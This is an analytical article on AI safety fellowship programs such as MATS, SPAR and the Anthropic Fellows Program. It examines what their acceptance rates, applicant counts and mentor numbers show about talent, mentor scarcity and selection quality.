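# What applicant numbers and acceptance rates of AI safety fellowships reveal

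## What do the programs publish, and what is being counted?

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term program, usually three to six months long, in which newcomers research the risks of advanced AI under an experienced mentor. Some fellows run experiments on language models, others work on theory, policy or security, and most aim to finish with a paper or a policy brief. Many people enter the field through a fellowship. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and runs its own fellowship, reports that over 35% of its past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety. Many programs report accepting only a few percent of applicants. People cite these acceptance rates as evidence that the field has more talent than mentors, that standards are rising, or that applying is hopeless. All three interpretations depend on whom a program counts as an applicant, which differs between programs.

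### The programs and how they choose

The best-known program is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley and London. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Its Summer 2026 round lasted 12 weeks, and the *Summer 2026* page listed 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS added its first autumn round in 2026 and now plans three rounds a year. Fellows receive a stipend, housing, meals and a budget for computing power.

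Several other full-time programs pay their fellows. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs Astra, an in-person program whose current round lasts from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page lists a stipend of $8,400 a month. In London, Pivotal takes about 25 fellows for nine weeks. LASR Labs, also in London, takes people for 13 weeks on a stipend of £11,000 and puts them in teams of three or four under one supervisor (Nawab, 2026). ERA, in Cambridge, also pays its fellows. ARENA, in London, is a five-week course in machine-learning skills rather than a mentored fellowship, though people often mention it alongside the others.

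SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is the large part-time program. It runs remotely for three months, typically at 5 to 20 hours a week, and pays no stipend. It offered more than 130 projects in Spring 2026. An extra participant requires little from the organizers beyond a mentor's time, whereas an extra MATS fellow needs a stipend, housing and a desk. Applicants also give up less, since they can do SPAR without leaving a degree or a job. Both differences affect how many people apply and how many get in.

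In most of these programs, mentors make the final choice. The MATS process for the round starting in January 2027 is the fullest version of the usual steps. Applicants fill in a general form, take a 20-minute reasoning test and name two references. Those who pass go on to central evaluations. For empirical research (experiments on AI systems), these are one or two standard assessments of research taste and coding. Applicants then apply to streams, each covering the research of one mentor or group of mentors, and answer questions specific to each stream. The mentors read these applications, often add an interview or a work test, and rank the people they would take. Finally, MATS matches the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

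Pivotal does something similar with a shorter form, which takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes per mentor. Shortlisted applicants then do a video interview, a work task and a personal interview. At SPAR, people apply directly to projects, and mentors rather than staff decide whom to accept. LASR Labs is an exception, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* by yeedrag (2025), who applied to seven programs. It admits people first and finds them a team and a project afterwards.

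### Where the numbers come from

The lowest rate with a named source belongs to the Anthropic Fellows Program. The version that spread online came from one of the fellows, who reported being among 32 people chosen from over 2,000 applicants, a rate of less than 1.3%. These numbers are not quite consistent, since 32 out of 2,000 is 1.6%, and a rate below 1.3% would require more than about 2,460 applicants. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025) gives the same 32 and a round 2,000 for the program's second cohort. It may not be an independent source, since the university was writing about its own student and could have gotten the count from him. Anthropic's call for applications reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025 but gives no number of applicants. The safest figure is 1.6%, based on a rounded applicant count.

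SPAR's acceptance rate is harder to establish. Kairos, which runs the program, reports 309 mentees (SPAR's word for fellows) on 80 projects in Fall 2025. For the same round, yeedrag gives an acceptance rate of around 18%, without a source, which would mean about 1,700 applicants. Kairos has also given a figure of 1,500 applications, in a forum comment correcting someone else's number, but didn't name the round. The comment is missing from Kairos's forum comments as they stood in June 2026, so Kairos probably wrote it later, and it may well refer to a later round. Until Kairos says which round it meant, the 1,500 applications shouldn't be combined with the 309 mentees to calculate an acceptance rate, even though the result, 20.6%, would be close to yeedrag's 18%.

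Pivotal says its acceptance rate is typically around 3%, though another of its posts is titled *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* With 25 places, a 3% rate implies about 800 applicants. No applicant count seems to be available for LASR Labs, Astra or ARENA. LASR Labs instead advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, Constellation that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, and ARENA how highly its 26 participants rated the course. For ERA, there is only yeedrag's recollection that about 20% of applicants reached the second round, 3% reached the final round and 1% received an offer.

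MATS has published more than most programs. Its Summer 2023 retrospective (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reported 461 applicants, of whom 69 entered a remote training phase and 60 went on to the research phase. The retrospective on the following winter reported 429 applicants and 63 places. For other rounds, MATS staff have mostly quoted acceptance rates. The rate was 33% in Summer 2022, the first round with open applications, and 4.3% in Summer 2025, or about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. For Winter 2024–25, MATS expected to take 80 people.

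The applicant counts for the five rounds from Summer 2024 on come from the MATS selection analysis (2026), an unsigned set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026 and hosted outside the MATS website. Whoever wrote it had access to the application records, mentor evaluations and alumni survey, and was advising on how to select the Autumn 2026 fellows. MATS does not appear to have published or acknowledged it. A note that something was "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI coding assistant did part of the work.

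Its counts look sound because they add up, and the 126 offers in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* are consistent with the 120 fellows that MATS announced. The commentary is less reliable. According to one passage, applicants to the Compute Infrastructure track advanced at higher rates at most stages than applicants to the much larger Empirical track, but the table on the same page shows lower rates at every stage. The text of *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants with a bachelor's degree, but the table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. It seems reasonable to use the counts and redo the arithmetic.

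| Program | Round | Applicants | Places | Rate | Denominator | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2022 | not given | not given | 33% | not specified | MATS staff |
| MATS | Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 in training, 60 in research | 15% or 13% | all applicants | Rocket and colleagues |
| MATS | Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% | all applicants | MATS retrospective |
| MATS | Winter 2024–25 | 878 | about 80 expected | about 9% (calculated) | completed applications | selection analysis for applicants, MATS for places |
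| MATS | Summer 2025 | about 2,300 (implied) | about 100 | 4.3% | first-stage applicants | MATS staff |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | 1,454 | about 100 | about 7% | people who completed all stages | MATS staff for the rate, selection analysis for applicants |
| MATS | Winter 2026 | 1,296 | not given | about 8% | unclear | yeedrag for the rate (hearsay), selection analysis for applicants |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% | everyone who completed the first form | selection analysis |
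| Anthropic Fellows | second cohort, 2025 | 2,000 | 32 | 1.6% (calculated) | all applicants, rounded | Virginia Tech |
| Pivotal | typical round | some 800 (implied) | about 25 | 3 to 3.5% | not specified | Pivotal |
| ERA | 2025 applications | not given | not given | about 1% | all applicants, apparently | yeedrag (hearsay) |
| SPAR | Fall 2025 | not given | 309 | about 18% | unclear | Kairos for places, yeedrag for the rate |
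| SPAR | not named | 1,500 | not given | none | applications | Kairos |

### One set of offers, several rates

The Summer 2026 round of MATS is the only one for which every stage of selection is visible. The analysis covers 2,203 applications, excluding duplicates. Applicants described their background and motivation and picked one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum bar, which left 1,991. Language models then graded these applications against rubrics. On the Empirical track, research skills counted for half of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The third stage had 804 people, who applied to particular streams and were reviewed by mentors for the first time. The mentors took 519 of them further, for example by inviting them to a work test or an interview. MATS made 126 offers and put another 63 people on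 the waitlist.

The 126 offers are 5.7% of everyone who applied, 6.3% of those who passed the first screen, 15.7% of the 804 who reached the mentors, and 24.3% of the 519 whom the mentors took further. All four rates are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to apply can use 5.7% as a first guess, while 15.7% is better for someone who has just reached the stream applications. The mentors' selectivity should also be measured from the 804, because central screening had removed 1,399 people before the mentors made any decisions.

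The single rate also combines tracks and mentors with very different rates. The Empirical track made offers to 6.4% of the people who selected it, and Compute Infrastructure made offers to 2.2%. These figures overlap because applicants could select several tracks. The track totals add up to 3,465, but there were only 2,203 applicants. Rates varied even more by mentor in the two earlier rounds for which MATS published them, from 0% to 31% in Summer 2023 and from 2.6% to 33% the following winter.

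The numerator can also vary. It may count offers or fellows, and these differ because some people decline. In Summer 2023, the MATS acceptance rate was 15% for the training phase and 13% for the research phase, which is the part most people mean by "doing MATS". For the 2024 extension phase, in which fellows continue their projects, the rate was 72% (36 of 50 applicants), but all of those applicants had already been through the main selection.

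### The MATS rate over time

The acceptance rate fell from 33% to 4.3% in three years, with a plateau and probably one small rise. In the rounds between, it was about 15% in both Summer 2023 and the following winter, roughly 9% in Winter 2024–25, 7% in Summer 2025, perhaps 8% in Winter 2026 and 5.7% in Summer 2026. Much of the drop came before Summer 2023, and no published count supports the initial 33%.

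Applicant numbers also rose unevenly, going from 461 to 429, then to 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 (the last figure includes seven duplicates that were later removed). Each winter round drew fewer people than the summer before it, possibly because students are free in summer. So comparing consecutive rounds can make interest appear to wane in winter and surge in summer.

Whether the MATS acceptance rate rose or fell between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 depends on which 2025 applicants are counted. It rose from 4.3% to 5.7% if all first-stage applicants are counted, but fell from about 7% to 5.7% if only those who completed the whole application are. With about 100 places, 4.3% implies some 2,300 first-stage applicants, of whom 1,454 completed everything. For Summer 2026, MATS shortened the general application to an hour or two for most people, and the 2,203 applicants are those who completed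 that form. They seem more comparable to the first-stage applicants of 2025 than to those who finished the whole process. If so, the pool did not grow and the acceptance rate rose. This is uncertain because MATS has not publicly defined "first-stage applicants", but it is at least as plausible as the reading in which applications grew by half.

### Comparing one program with another

Acceptance rates are even harder to compare across programs than within one. A program with a short form collects more casual applicants than one with a long form, which lowers its rate without changing who gets in. By the rates in the table, ERA is the hardest to enter, followed by Anthropic, Pivotal, MATS and SPAR. By yeedrag's own log, applying took 22 hours for MATS, nine for SPAR and three and a half for ERA. yeedrag got an offer from ERA, despite its supposed 1% rate, but not from MATS, where the rate is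 supposedly 8%. One person's results prove little, but they are a reason to be cautious about ranking programs by these rates.

SPAR's acceptance rate depends on whether we count people or their applications to individual projects. The 18% is a person's chance of getting onto any project, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives a range of 13% to 33%, depending on how many projects a person applied to. In Fall 2025, projects drew between five and 249 applications each. With 309 mentees on 80 projects, the average project took about four people. If the most popular project also took four, it accepted 1.6% of its applications, the same rate as the Anthropic Fellows Program, even though SPAR looks like the least selective program in the table.

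Different kinds of programs can have similar acceptance rates. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, or 5.8%, almost the same rate as MATS in Summer 2026. But the Cooperative AI fellowship funds doctoral students, who have already been admitted by a university and have a supervisor.

The applicant pools also overlap. Astra accepts the coding-test score and references that an applicant has already given MATS, so a second application takes much less work than the first, and yeedrag advises pasting polished MATS answers into other programs' forms. Adding up several programs' applicants would count yeedrag up to seven times, and nobody has published a figure for how many different people are applying.

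## Do low acceptance rates show that mentors are scarcer than talent?

An acceptance rate is the number of places divided by the number of applicants, and the number of places is the number of mentors times the average number of fellows each mentor takes. In Summer 2025, MATS had 57 mentors and 98 fellows, or 1.7 fellows per mentor. With roughly 2,300 applicants, it would have needed about 760 places and 440 mentors to match its Summer 2022 acceptance rate of 33%.

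A low acceptance rate alone can't show that mentors are scarcer than talent. The rate can be low because many people apply, because there are few mentors, or because mentors set a high bar and would rather leave a place empty than lower it. Suppose a program gets 1,000 applications and accepts 30 people, or 3%. If 300 of the applicants could do good research, the program needs more mentors, or more money to support their fellows. If only 30 could and the program has 30 places, it is the right size. If only 30 could and it has 50 places, it needs better applicants.

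### The argument for a mentor bottleneck

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, is the best-known advocate of this claim and has called the number of mentors and research programs the field's main bottleneck. When MATS still accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd argued that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship, because much of what mentors know is hard to put into words. Few people can offer such an apprenticeship. Kidd added that many of the applicants MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who had no better option.

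Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that many research areas could absorb more people, including AI control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check). This is a reply to the objection that the field lacks good ideas for more people to work on. Kidd wants more people to start organizations, and more research managers to help existing mentors.

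Research managers can take on some of the supervision that mentors would otherwise do. A MATS fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with strategy and stuck projects. After speaking to Kidd, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reported in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that research managers are hard to find. The job requires both management skills and some familiarity with the research, and most people who care about AI safety would rather do research themselves. But a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and experience in project management or executive coaching can be enough. If so, programs could relieve part of the mentor shortage without finding more senior researchers.

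In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. He found that technical organizations often lacked senior people to supervise junior ones. Money didn't solve this, because a senior researcher can supervise only so many people well. These organizations therefore hired people who needed little supervision. Some larger ones could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

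Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It's also about jobs, so it supports the claim about fellowships only to the extent that the same senior people supervise both employees and fellows. The sources also overlap, since Kidd gave Teichman guidance and editorial support, and 80,000 Hours was relaying a conversation with Kidd. MATS raises money to train researchers, so it benefits if donors believe the field is short of training capacity. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, also concludes that senior researchers are scarce, but Żurek warns that the review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. It does cite similar findings from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses.

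### Paying for results instead of mentoring

In late 2025, an incoming MATS fellow proposed a way around the mentor bottleneck. Researchers would post open questions on a public website, and organizations would offer bounties for the ones they wanted answered. Anyone could submit a paper to claim a bounty. Many people could work at once without a mentor, so the limit would be money rather than researchers' time. Newcomers could also see from the bounties which questions experienced people think are worth several months of work.

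The proposal included a useful test of whether a low acceptance rate is a problem. A rate below 5% is bad only if more than 5% of applicants could make meaningful progress, since rejecting some of them slows the field.

Someone still has to judge the papers. The proposal was to use a prediction market on, for example, how many citations a paper would get. The sponsor would bet against the paper reaching some number, and its authors would bet that it would, shortly before publishing. One reader objected that citations favor people who already have academic connections. Another couldn't afford to work unpaid for nine months for a probable £60,000, since they would get nothing if they failed or a rival finished first.

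Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, raised the more basic objection that checking solutions takes a lot of time and that few research problems are both important and precise enough for a bounty. Nanda expected an hour of mentoring at MATS to produce more research than an hour spent setting and judging bounties. The fellow who made the proposal conceded that it would probably add to researchers' workload. Kidd is more optimistic and has called for more bounties and contests for ideas, but Nanda's objection is strong because bounties would take up the researchers' time they are supposed to save.

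### How many good applicants does MATS turn away?

To apply the 5% test, we need to know how many applicants could do useful work. The closest thing to a count comes from the MATS selection analysis for Summer 2026. At least one stream ranked each of 189 applicants, of whom 126 got offers and 63 were on the waitlist. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, which summarizes one part of the analysis, rankings are a better sign of mentors' approval than offers, because cohort size limits only the offers.

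By this measure, 8.6% of applicants were good enough and 5.7% got offers, so MATS would have needed about 50% more places to take everyone a mentor wanted. This surplus of talent was small compared with the 2,077 applicants who got no offer. The surplus also varied by track. In the stage-by-stage counts, 73% of ranked applicants who had selected the Empirical track got offers, compared with 48% of those who had selected Theory, though some people selected both.

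The 63 may understate the surplus, since a mentor with room for one or two fellows has little reason to rank more applicants than they need, however many are good enough. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that each ranked at least five people. Their lists averaged about eight names, and the longest had 24. Together the lists had 206 entries, more than the 189 people ranked in the entire round, so some mentors must have wanted the same applicants.

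Mentors also saw only 804 applicants, mainly because MATS had removed 1,187 others based on a central score. MATS made some exceptions, which *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes. A language model recommended 118 people for particular streams other than Nanda's, and mentors ranked 13 of them, roughly half the rate for Empirical applicants at that stage. Nanda runs a separate selection process, and eight of the 14 Nanda trainees who had failed the central screening still ended up on a list. That share is high, but Nanda presumably already knew their work.

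Another 14 people advanced because of top coding-test scores, and mentors ranked five of them. The analysis compares them with the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally, none of whom were ranked. But the coding-test group had slightly higher central scores than the average Empirical applicant at that stage (2.55 against 2.46), so its success is weak evidence that the central score misses good people. The other exceptions are more informative. If mentors would have ranked even one in 20 of the 1,187 people whom the central score eliminated, the surplus would nearly double.

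*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* gives its own writer as an example of someone other programs missed. The writer got into MATS after several other fellowships rejected them, then gave the first spotlight talk at the MATS symposium with a co-author.

The figure of 63 may also be too high. A mentor who lists eight people for two places may be keen on the first three and merely willing to take the rest. Some rankings may be partly noise. Across the 25 streams, the correlation between a mentor's order and the central score ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Mentors who disagreed with the score may have noticed something it didn't capture, or they may have chosen almost at random among similar people, and the lists are too short to tell which.

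Other programs also seem to think they reject capable people. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), which compares rejection letters from more than 20 organizations, describes "near misses" who would have been a good fit if there had been room. SPAR has a separate rejection letter for applicants in the top 10%. The Horizon Career Accelerator, a policy program, invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to talent lists, which suggests that it considers them capable.

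### MATS also turns away mentors

MATS turns away many people who volunteer to mentor, so a lack of willing mentors is presumably not the only problem. Its acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% in Summer 2022 to 27% in Winter 2026. In Summer 2025, MATS used 57 of the 115 prospective mentors who applied. If it had used all 115, with the same number of fellows for each, it would have had about 198 places, and the acceptance rate for fellows would have been 8.6% instead of 4.3%.

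Kidd's explanation is that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, and a committee rates them and picks some to keep the research varied. But MATS may also have rejected good mentors because it lacked the money, space or staff for more fellows. The 27% is itself an acceptance rate, so it could reflect a high bar, a small number of places or a growing number of volunteers. MATS doesn't appear to have published its reasons for rejecting mentors, so the shortage could be of mentors who meet its standard, of resources to support their fellows, or of both.

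The next summer's figures suggest that mentor numbers weren't the only limit. From Summer 2025 to Summer 2026, mentors increased by about 75%, from 57 to 100, but fellows increased by only 22%, from 98 to 120, so the average number of fellows per mentor fell from 1.7 to 1.2. Perhaps MATS could recruit mentors faster than it could pay for and house fellows. Or perhaps more mentors were sharing streams and giving less time each, as may have happened in the "megastream" of Anthropic and OpenAI mentors. Either way, the number of mentors is a poor guide to how many fellows a program can take.

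MATS moved to three rounds a year to expand its capacity. This should help a lot if offices and staff would otherwise be underused between rounds. It will help less if mentors' time is the limit, unless the extra round attracts mentors who couldn't take part in the other two.

### Programs with empty places

Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many also have acceptance rates below 3%. If that's right, more mentors wouldn't have increased the number of fellows in those programs. Żurek found that at least a few of the 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships also left places unfilled, and suggests that they may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements.

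Someone who has worked with ML4Good, which runs short training programs, explained how a program can reject most applicants and still have empty places. It might get 100 applications, find that 15 applicants meet a fixed bar, and run with 15 participants although it had room for 25. Its acceptance rate would be 15%.

However, places can go unfilled even when capable applicants aren't scarce. Żurek also argues that programs with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each one and probably lose promising people more or less at random. A good applicant may also not suit any of the mentors who have room. In May 2026, Żurek attributed the finding about unfilled places to research that would appear soon, but it doesn't seem to have appeared since. Without the names of the programs or the number of unfilled places, it's hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

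### Has capacity kept pace with interest?

In the comments on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, its writer at Pivotal guessed instead that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed about the same for two years because capacity had grown along with interest. Pivotal itself went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, though the 38 probably covers more than one round, since a round usually has about 25. For Pivotal's rate to have stayed at 3%, its applicants would have had to increase from 500 to almost 1,300. Pivotal doesn't seem to have published the applicant counts needed to check whether they did.

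The guess doesn't fit MATS for most of that period. Between Winter 2023–24 and Summer 2025, the number of places rose by 56%, from 63 to 98, while the number of applicants more than tripled. The guess fits the following year better, when places grew by about a fifth and the number of applicants may not have grown at all, so capacity perhaps began to catch up with interest.

### From fellowship places to jobs

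More fellowship places also mean more people looking for jobs afterwards. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. Part-time programs probably account for many of them, since SPAR alone had 309 mentees in one round. Most of those who stay in the field will need an employer with somebody to supervise them, and Teichman's interviewees said they lacked supervisors.

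Fellowships help with hiring. The interviewees put the most trust in having worked with a candidate directly, or in a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they knew, and a fellowship can provide both. But some wanted longer trials because they found that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

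The interviewees also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI coding tools, because they noticed badly designed code that junior engineers often accepted. When a reader asked how well the predictions in the 2024 version of the report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked.

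Fellowships don't train people for most of the jobs that employers struggle to fill. Besides research managers, 80,000 Hours lists founders, mid-career professionals and executives who have run teams of 30 or more. Żurek adds senior operations staff and grantmakers, and has heard that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Such a job would have an acceptance rate under 1%, even though the employer was short of talent.

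Nobody seems to have published how long AI safety jobs stay open or how many people apply for each kind. Those figures would show whether employers have room for this year's fellows. If Teichman's interviewees are typical, many employers don't, and extra fellowship places will relieve the shortage only to the extent that fellows later become supervisors.

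## Do the rates measure how good applicants or fellows are?

A 5% acceptance rate doesn't prove that the fellows are the best 5% of the people who want to do AI safety research, because one person may submit several applications and the program may not be good at telling who is best.

### Applications are not people

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programs, and each program has 50 places. Every program gets 1,000 applications and reports an acceptance rate of 5%. But the programs have 250 places in total, so if nobody takes more than one, 25% of the applicants become fellows.

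If five programs each accept 50 of the same 1,000 applicants, the share who get at least one offer depends on whether the programs choose the same people. If each program chose at random, 22.6% of applicants would get at least one offer, since the chance of five rejections is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77.4%. If all five programs chose the same 50 people and ran at different times of year, those 50 could do every program and the other 950 would get no offers. The published acceptance rate for each program would be 5% in both cases.

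Real programs are somewhere in between. Among some 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one, so together they filled at least 729 places. At that ratio, the 250 places in the example would go to at most 206 people, or about 21% of applicants. This is a rough guide, because alumni may have done their fellowships over several years, while the example covers a single season.

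Some applicants also get offers from more than one program. In the season when yeedrag applied to seven programs, Astra made an offer after 17.5 hours of forms, tests and interviews, and ERA made one too. Someone with two offers for the same months has to decline one, and that program can then offer the place to someone lower on its list.

### Do rejected applicants keep coming back?

The programmer Joel Spolsky raised a related problem in an essay on hiring in Joel on Software (2005). Rejected applicants go on to apply for other jobs, so a company that hires the best of 200 applicants may not have hired from the top 0.5% of programmers. In Spolsky's extreme case, the worst 199 of a million programmers apply for every job and never get one. Each employer hires one applicant in 200, but that person may be only slightly better than the other 199.

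*You Are Not Hiring the Top 1%* presented the argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, as an example of a statistical fallacy. A LessWrong commenter later quoted Spolsky in reply to the proposal for research bounties, arguing that good people apply to a few places and get in immediately, while bad people apply everywhere, over and over. The fellow who proposed the bounties answered that many mentors publicly praise the quality of applicants. This praise is some evidence that applicants are good, though mentors may remember the best applications better than the typical ones.

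The evidence from MATS is better. In Summer 2026, about 26% of applicants said they had applied to MATS before. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, part of the MATS selection analysis, mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants (86 of 567) but 6.2% of first-timers (102 of 1,633), so almost half of the people mentors wanted had applied before. If Spolsky's extreme case described MATS, returning applicants should have been the weakest people in the pool.

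The MATS analysis attributes most of this difference to the earlier stages and describes the gap as much narrower among Empirical applicants who reached the mentors, but this holds only for the ratio between the two groups' rates. Mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants they saw and 14.6% of the first-timers, so the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.8 while the gap grew from 9 to 11 percentage points. The two groups had almost the same average central score at that stage (2.51 and 2.44 out of 4), so mentors were probably responding to something the score didn't measure.

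It isn't clear why returning applicants do better. They may have learned more about AI safety, or just how to fill in the form. If people who came close usually try again and people who failed at the first stage usually give up, returning applicants will also look strong even if nobody has improved. Some may already have been fellows, since MATS occasionally takes the same person twice. The form recorded only whether they had applied before, not when or how far they got. MATS could answer part of this by matching applicants to its records from earlier rounds.

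The data also cover only one program. Someone applying to MATS for the first time may have been turned down by several other programs, so Spolsky's objection could still apply across the field. Within MATS, repeat applications can account for only a small part of the low rate. If each round brought in 1,633 new people and made 126 offers, all to different people, 7.7% of newcomers would eventually get an offer, compared with the 5.7% of applicants who got one in Summer 2026.

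### How well does MATS pick people?

A program that chose fellows at random could accept 1% of its applicants, and its fellows would on average be no better than the people it rejected. So a low acceptance rate is evidence of strong fellows only if the selection process favors stronger applicants.

One test is whether the central score that MATS gave applicants agreed with the mentors' own choices. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures this with the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked, with a tie counting as half. A useless score would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one 1. The AUC was 0.82 among all 1,683 people who selected the Empirical track, and 0.68 among the 791 of them who reached the mentors.

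The 0.82 is partly circular because the same score had decided who reached the mentors, so most low scorers had no chance to show that it was wrong about them. The 0.68 avoids this problem, but it probably understates how well the score would work on everyone. Most people at that stage had fairly high scores, and small differences between high scores predict less than the difference between a high score and a low one (an effect called range restriction).

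Some low scorers still reached the mentors, mostly through the exceptions MATS made. In the Empirical track, mentors ranked 3 of the 55 people who reached them from the lowest-scoring fifth, and 97 of the 337 from the highest-scoring fifth. This suggests that the score identifies many of the weakest applicants.

It is much less reliable in the middle. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends a firm cutoff at around the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach the mentors, on the grounds that people below it have almost no chance. But among the 575 people in its table, a cutoff at either percentile would have removed about a quarter of those the mentors wanted. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth, 7% of the second, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. Those four tenths contained 33 of the 130 ranked applicants.

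Being ranked also isn't the same as doing good research, so a second test is whether applications predict how mentors rate fellows during the program. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses features such as coding scores and education and, in the two later rounds, central reviewers' ratings of things like publications. These explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in Winter 2024–25, 34% in Summer 2025 and 26% in Winter 2026. A figure of 100% would mean that every fellow's rating could be calculated from their application, and 0% that the application was no help. The accompanying text gives a figure below 25% for every round, which is wrong for the two later ones.

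Even the correct figures are hard to interpret, because they come from only 57, 67 and 55 fellows. With so few people, some features will correlate with the ratings by chance. The two later rounds each had at least seven features, and seven columns of random numbers would on average explain about 11% of the variance among 67 people and 13% among 55. The 34% and 26% are therefore probably too high as estimates of how well the same features would predict ratings in a new round, and the 8% is not much more than chance would produce.

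However, all of these people had been good enough to get into MATS, and nobody knows how mentors would have rated the applicants who were rejected. Because of this range restriction, if applications explain a quarter of the differences among fellows, they could explain much more of the differences among all applicants.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that scores on CodeSignal's coding test predicted who got into MATS, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 in three rounds. But among fellows, the correlation between those scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, so mentors did not tend to rate fellows with higher scores more highly. The analysis takes this as strong evidence against using the test to score applicants.

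That conclusion may be too strong. Someone who gets into MATS with a weak coding score usually has another strength, such as good publications, while an excellent coder can get in with fewer other strengths. Fellows with low coding scores will therefore tend to be stronger in other ways, which can hide a real benefit of coding skill or even make coding skill look harmful. The results suggest that coding scores are of little use for choosing between people who are already good enough to get in, but they don't show what would happen if MATS stopped testing and admitted much weaker coders.

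*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the central score and results on a work test designed by Anthropic. This comparison has the same problem, because all 87 people in it had already passed several stages of selection.

MATS can probably distinguish strong applicants from weak ones, so its fellows should be better than its average applicant. But there is little reason to think they are exactly the best 5.7%. The MATS analysis describes fine distinctions within the top fifth as largely guesswork, and most of the difficult decisions are among those applicants.

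### Has the bar risen?

Kidd and Oliver Habryka disagreed about this in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, thought the median participant had obviously become weaker over the last few rounds. He said half of the people finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

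Kidd rejected that last claim, citing the fall in the acceptance rate from 33% to 4.3%. Kidd also said that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores, had consistently increased.

Habryka replied that the falling acceptance rate fits the opposite view equally well. As a program becomes more prestigious and leads to better-paid jobs, more people have a reason to make themselves look like the kind of applicant it selects. Its measures of quality then become less reliable, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A falling acceptance rate is a sign of this growing pressure, and Habryka said that a rising one would have been evidence against the theory. Since both sides expect the rate to fall, it can't settle the argument. Kidd later agreed that the rate wasn't meant to be evidence on its own.

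Coding scores have a similar weakness. If MATS favors people with high scores and chooses from a growing pool, its fellows' scores will tend to rise whether or not their research improves.

Mentor ratings are more relevant, but they haven't risen steadily in recent rounds. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for the four rounds from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026. Kidd wrote before the Winter 2026 round, when the three most recent averages were almost the same. The averages also don't show the continuous decline that Habryka described. The latest round had the highest average, and 40% of its fellows were rated at least 8, compared with 25% in the round before.

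These averages come from different mentors, who may want different things. Habryka guessed that ratings had gone up because more mentors now looked mainly for machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and saw the change as a good thing. MATS had moved from theoretical toward empirical research, and its mentors increasingly cared about whether fellows could carry out research rather than how much they knew about AI safety strategy.

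Kidd and Habryka disagree mainly about what a good fellow is. If the program should produce people who can run experiments well, Kidd's measures are reasonable, though the evidence for a steady rise is weak. If it should produce people who understand the risks and can judge which research matters, those measures could all improve while the fellows got worse. Habryka didn't think MATS selection was worse than useless, and he accepted that taking everyone would be bad.

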